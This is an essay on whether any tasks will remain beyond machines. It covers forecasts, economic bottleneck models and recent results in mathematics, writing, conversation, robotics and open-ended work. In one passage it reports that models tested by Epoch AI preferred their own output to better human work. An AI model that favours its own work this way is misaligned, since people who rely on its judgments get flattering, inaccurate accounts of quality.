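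Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are the best-known critics of this way of thinking who also expect AI to improve quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than its abilities do. Even if AI designed a new drug in a week, patients would still wait years for clinical trials unless regulators and researchers found a faster way to test it. They also see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and those with easily checked results, where AI has improved rapidly. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

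That result counts against an early date for automated research. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had estimated a more than 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. But Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test as models improve. They disagree with Clark about the pace, and neither side argues for a permanent limit.

Heads of AI companies have also predicted that AI will take on physical work, though they differ on when. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that people would probably keep an advantage in the physical world for a significant time. In the long run, he expected AI to become so capable and cheap that such advantages would no longer protect human work. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI would do assembly-line work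 within a decade and make scientific discoveries in the decades after that. His *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) reversed the order, with novel insights likely in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027. Both men have a commercial interest in high expectations, so their statements are better evidence of what their companies are aiming for than of what will happen.

### What a small human remainder would do

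Suppose the sceptics are right about a few tasks and wrong about the rest. One might expect a small remainder to make little difference. But economists have shown that it could limit the whole economy, for a reason that William Baumol described in 1967. When some sectors become much more productive and others don't, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending. Aghion and colleagues apply this to automation. A simple case of their model, with machines doing 90% of tasks and people doing the other 10%, is:

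output = 1 / (0.9/A + 0.1/H)

A is the amount produced of each automated task and H is the amount produced of each human task. Both start at 1, so output starts at 1. If A then grows while H stays the same:

| A | Output | Share of spending that goes to human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% |
| no limit | 10 | 100% |

Even with unlimited machine output, the economy grows only tenfold. But if all the workers whose tasks were automated move into the human tasks, ten times as many people do each one, H rises to 10, and the economy can produce up to 100 times the original amount. An economy growing at 2.5% a year would take about 93 years to grow tenfold and 186 years to grow a hundredfold, so the cap would still leave room for enormous expansion.

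The size of the cap depends heavily on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is ½ in the example. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a general formula for research work. If a share α of tasks is automated and machine labour is unlimited, research output can rise by at most a factor of

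(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With 90% of tasks automated, this gives:

- 10 if tasks can't substitute for one another at all (σ = 0)
- 100 if σ = ½
- 10 billion if σ = 0.9

At σ = 1 the cap disappears, and Aghion and colleagues show that growth can become explosive even if people still do some of the tasks. Automating more tasks also raises the cap. With σ at ½, increasing the share of tasks automated from 90% to 99% raises it from 100 to 10,000. Nobody knows σ for an economy in which machines do nearly everything, so we can't tell from the model whether the remaining 1% would be a serious constraint or a trivial one.

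The cap also assumes that the remainder is permanent. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the share left to humans shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth stays steady indefinitely, and workers still receive about two thirds of income. In another recent model, by Davidson and others, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). But when Jones and Tonetti fitted a similar model to past US growth, they found that automation speeds growth up remarkably slowly, because unautomated tasks hold back the rest.

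Bottlenecks can exist without involving human labor. Aghion and colleagues note that computers became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, whereas power plants have improved only modestly and thermodynamics limits how much further they can improve. A fully automated economy could still be short of energy. Slow growth despite abundant, capable machines would therefore not show that some tasks still required people.

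### Whether the last human tasks would matter

Restrepo disputes that work left to people must hold back growth. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand or become endlessly more valuable for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, can stay fixed while the economy grows without limit. Restrepo assumes that computers can do any task, including physical and social ones, at some finite cost, and that computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because if only a fixed number of people did one such task, the value of doing more of it would rise until it exceeded the cost of using computers.

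Any work that only people still do is then supplementary, so it doesn't slow growth. If labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, total wages end up at least as high as before AI. But no wage can exceed the cost of having computers do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows.

Restrepo says that much of today's work "may never be automated" because it may never be worth the computing power, not because machines couldn't do it. People would go on doing this work cheaply, and society would use its computers for something more valuable, such as fusion energy. AI Impacts asked when machines would be cheaper as well as better, so a respondent could accept Restrepo's whole model and answer "never".

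An essential task that machines cannot do at any price would hold back growth in both Restrepo's model and that of Aghion and colleagues, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo's result depends on assuming, without proof, that no such task exists.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops that assumption. If at least one essential physical task has an infinite automation cost, workers keep a fixed share of income forever. But Bara assumes the infinite cost and suggests energy or the need to react in real time as possible causes. It is hard to see how either could be an absolute barrier, since the human body does these tasks on the energy from a few meals a day. The argument from existence is most useful here because it makes an infinite cost implausible, though it can't show that the cost is low.

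Bara finds that automation still comes if the cost is merely very high. In a numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing as mental work, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. Machines can take over all mental work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92. These inputs are rough guesses, and the 80-year gap is very sensitive to them. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would shrink to about 23 years.

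### Jobs that could last without a technical limit

Economists expect many people to go on working even if machines become extremely capable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 69 economists about a scenario in which, by 2030, AI matches highly competent chief executives and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. They gave it a 14% chance. If it happened, the median economist expected 55% of US adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025, and attributed only about half of that fall to AI. Because these figures include people looking for work, they don't show how many would have jobs, but the economists did not expect work to disappear soon after machines could do it.

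Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, lists several reasons why some jobs may last. Regulations protect licensed professions, customers prefer a person in certain roles, and someone has to check the machine's work where mistakes have serious consequences, as in law, medicine and finance. Checking could become the main job left. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, will limit growth. That is plausible while people can't trust the machines, but it depends on how reliable the machines are and whether one can check another.

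None of these reasons shows that machines will never be able to do a task. A legislature could let software prescribe medicine without the software becoming any more capable. Liability rules can also change, for instance to hold the manufacturer responsible for mistakes instead of a doctor. Customers may change their minds too. Restrepo asks whether parents would really refuse a far better automated diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch.

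Some preferences for human workers will probably last, because the customer is paying for a human being. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but fans still watch people play, and few would pay the same to watch two computers. Better machines wouldn't change that, and AI Impacts told its respondents to leave such cases out.

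## How past claims about what machines cannot do have fared

People have been predicting the limits of machines for long enough to check many of the predictions. The best-known set comes from the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, argued that with enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task that did not run into one of three *engineering bottlenecks*:

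- *Perception and manipulation*, such as finding and handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room.
- *Creative intelligence*, which means coming up with ideas that are both new and valuable.
- *Social intelligence*, as in negotiation, persuasion and care.

They thought computers were unlikely to take over occupations that rely on these abilities "over the next decade or two", but did not say that computers never would.

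To quantify this, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations they felt sure about, using 1 if computers could do all of an occupation's tasks and 0 if not. They also took nine ratings for each occupation from the O*NET database, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and labels, then used it to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 made up 47% of US employment.

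Frey and Osborne's 47% is an estimate of what machines could do. They did not try to predict employment, though many people have quoted the figure as a forecast of job losses. The figure also depends on the original 70 judgments. When the model learned from half of the labels and predicted the other half, it ranked an occupation labelled 1 above one labelled 0 about 89% of the time. This suggests that the researchers labelled consistently, but the same result could occur if they had made the same mistake throughout.

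Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne withdrew some of their earlier claims. Their model had put journalists, scientists and software engineers at low risk of automation, but by then chatbots could write essays and code. They accepted that AI could do many online social tasks, and creative work that recombines existing ideas. They still expected that, "in the absence of major breakthroughs", people would keep work that depends on meeting in person, real originality or handling unpredictable physical surroundings. That condition makes the prediction hard to test, because anyone can call a later AI success a breakthrough.

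### Creative and intellectual work

Frey and Osborne always thought that creative machines were possible in principle. In their view, a program can easily produce something new, but it is hard to tell the program what counts as valuable. They later used the example of Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal from a plumbing supplier that Duchamp presented as art, and asked what prompt he could have given a machine to come up with it.

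Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that researchers still gave AI only an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years.

The second milestone took three years. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. It is disputed whether this met the survey's requirement that AI work without further human input. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says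 that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague, which OpenAI denies having seen.

The respondents had not said AI would never do this. Someone who sees an even chance within 27 years also sees some chance within three, so a single early success counts against the forecast but doesn't refute it. The other milestone is harder to judge, because AI would have to routinely choose the theorems as well as prove them.

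Software can't check the quality of writing as it can check a proof, so researchers have to ask readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models for short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages without knowing which ones AI had written. When the models worked from ordinary prompts, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers' passages. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages for both quality and style.

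This supports what Frey and Osborne conceded about recombining existing ideas. It is weak evidence about originality, because the task was imitation and a passage of up to 450 words doesn't need a plot. But most paid writing doesn't require originality like Duchamp's. A company could automate product descriptions in its usual style even if AI never founded an artistic movement.

### Conversation and persuasion

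In 2013, Frey and Osborne pointed out that computers failed at social tasks even when they communicated only by typed text. They cited an annual competition based on the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a program and has to say which is which. The programs kept losing, and Frey and Osborne's explanation was that they lacked common sense, which people find hard to put into words.

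That evidence no longer holds. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at once. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real person. Chatting for five minutes is very different from calming a frightened patient, but companies have also given AI social tasks with money at stake. Frey and Osborne mention that Walmart was already using it in 2023 to negotiate prices with some suppliers.

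Frey and Osborne now rest their case on meetings in person. Some doctors, for example, are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicine, and Frey and Osborne think trust built through personal relationships helps. This argument combines two claims. The first is that a machine without a body can't do what the doctor does, though a better robot or a convincing video call might change that. The second is that patients trust the doctor because the doctor is human. If the second is true, the job may last, but because of patients' preferences rather than a technical limit.

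### Physical work

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests like an adult, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This contrast is now known as Moravec's paradox.

The usual explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, gripping and keeping their balance for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make human brains extremely good at these things. Mathematics is recent, and people do it badly by comparison, so a machine has less to beat. Schaal (2025) infers in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* that people should differ little in old skills, such as picking up a cup, and a great deal in new ones, such as proving a theorem. The explanation accounts for the order in which machines have learned things, but it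 doesn't show that engineers will need as long as evolution did, or that they can't catch up.

Roboticists disagree about how close robots are to human dexterity. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots won't become dexterous by watching videos of people. Dexterity depends on touch, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Engineers have decades of experience recording images and speech, but no similar experience with touch. Brooks's argument doesn't rule out other ways of training robots.

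The start-up Sunday Robotics is trying a different method. Volunteers do housework in a sensor-covered glove that closely matches the hand of Memo, the company's wheeled robot, and Memo then practises on its own. IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) reports the company's claim that Memo folded clothes successfully more than 99% of the time in unfamiliar homes. Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, concedes that robot demonstrations are hard to compare, because viewers rarely know how many attempts a robot needed or under what conditions it worked.

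Sunday has since published results from customers' homes. 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that Memo worked for several weeks in autumn 2026 in 20 households it had not seen before. It did 121 folding jobs, totalling 1,860 items, and worked without remote control for 99.8% of the time. These figures don't quite meet the surveys' milestone of folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee, because a robot can work unaided and still be slow. But the 2023 respondents' forecast that this milestone would be reached within ten years now looks about right or a little cautious.

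Other companies are attempting whole rooms. Figure AI's humanoid robots tidied 30 San Francisco homes without knowing the layouts in advance, and *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* (Bernard, 2026) describes the result as almost free of mishaps. A San Francisco company offers humanoid robots as a cleaning service, according to *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026). In 2013, Frey and Osborne used the clutter of ordinary homes as their example of what robots couldn't handle. They said engineers were unlikely to solve perception and manipulation fully within a decade or two. That period runs until 2033, so they may still prove right.

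Running has turned out to be easier for robots than housework. The surveys asked when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest humans over 5 kilometres of city streets, and in 2023 respondents expected this too within ten years. In April 2026, a humanoid built by the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometres in about 12 minutes, beating the human road record of 12:49, though it hasn't raced the best humans over that distance. But DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still counts folding a single towel among the trickiest things robots do.

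Wiring a new house is probably much further off. The 2023 respondents estimated that it would take 17 years, or until 2040. A robot would have to do the whole job from a one-sentence instruction and the information an electrician would get. It would need to pull cable through walls, work in cramped corners and notice when the building doesn't match the plan, and a mistake could start a fire. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this yet. But the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could manage it within a year of deciding to try, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't prove that the task is infeasible.

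### Judgment and open-ended work

Many people who accept that AI can pass exams doubt that it can handle a real assignment. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests this with freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

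In the same month, the research group Epoch AI published much less favorable results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the output by hand. None met its standard for staff on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

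These results are compatible, because a freelance client has usually already decided what they want, whereas a researcher has to decide what is worth finding out. The best model still fell short in almost 60% of freelance projects, but the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year, which gives little reason to treat the remaining failures as permanent.

The broadest evidence comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They gave 41 language models examples of more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, and people with experience of the work made over 60,000 judgments of the answers. Evaluators rated whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. Across all models:

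- 60% of answers were at least good enough to use.
- 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's.
- 27% were better than an average worker's.

The models' success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 for work that is just good enough. They call this an upper bound because it assumes progress continues at the same pace.

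The study can't show a permanent limit, since the researchers kept only tasks with a substantial text component where a language model seemed likely to save time. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job family, 69%, but this reflects the paperwork in repair jobs because the researchers excluded purely physical activities.

### Which jobs look least exposed

*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that a given AI technology could do or speed up. Schaal had a language model score about 19,000 tasks on features such as how much digital training data exists and how much tacit knowledge the work needs. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compared several exposure measures and found that they agree in ranking well-paid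 jobs as more exposed.

Low exposure to automation is a poor guide to what machines will never do, because the rankings change when the technology does. Frey and Osborne rated scientists and software engineers as fairly safe, but newer rankings place those jobs among the most exposed. Schaal finds no positive relationship between his own index and those made before language models. His index is meant to measure how automatable a task is in general, rather than what today's machines can do, but it relies partly on how much training data exists, and companies like Sunday are producing more.

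Exposure studies also tend to overlook that engineers can redesign the work. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters, who carried ladders through the streets to light gas lamps. The job would have seemed safe if judged by whether a machine could climb a lamp post. Electric street lights that could be switched from a substation made the climbing unnecessary, so nobody ever built such a machine. Exposure measures can also overstate how much work will be automated. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that they show what is feasible and leave out the costs, laws and habits that decide whether anyone adopts it.

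### How much the failed predictions prove

Several claims about machines' limits have proved wrong. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something computers could hardly be expected to do, because nobody could write down all the rules a driver follows. Six years later, Google announced that its experimental cars were driving on public roads, and driverless taxis now make such turns every day. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the board game Go, but one did so 19 years later.

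Optimists have a bad record too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better within five years, but hospitals still train and employ them. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well as a shop worker within about six years, which was also too optimistic. Grace and colleagues report that respondents to later surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey.

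The failure of some predictions that a thing will never be done doesn't show that all such predictions are wrong. A prediction of "never" can be settled only when somebody does the thing, because it has no deadline after which it would be proved right. Every settled one has therefore failed, and this would be so even if most of the others were true. Some are almost certainly true, such as the prediction that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, which would break the laws of thermodynamics.

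The reasons these predictions failed are more informative than the number that failed. Levy and Murnane assumed that a computer needs written rules, but engineers then built machines that learn from examples. Frey and Osborne made a similar mistake about conversation when they said that people would have to supply a program with common sense. After these failures, a claim that machines will never do a task deserves much less trust if it rules out only one way of building them. The failures would not weaken a claim based on a law of nature, but no known law prevents a robot from wiring a house. As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet tested a robot on that task.
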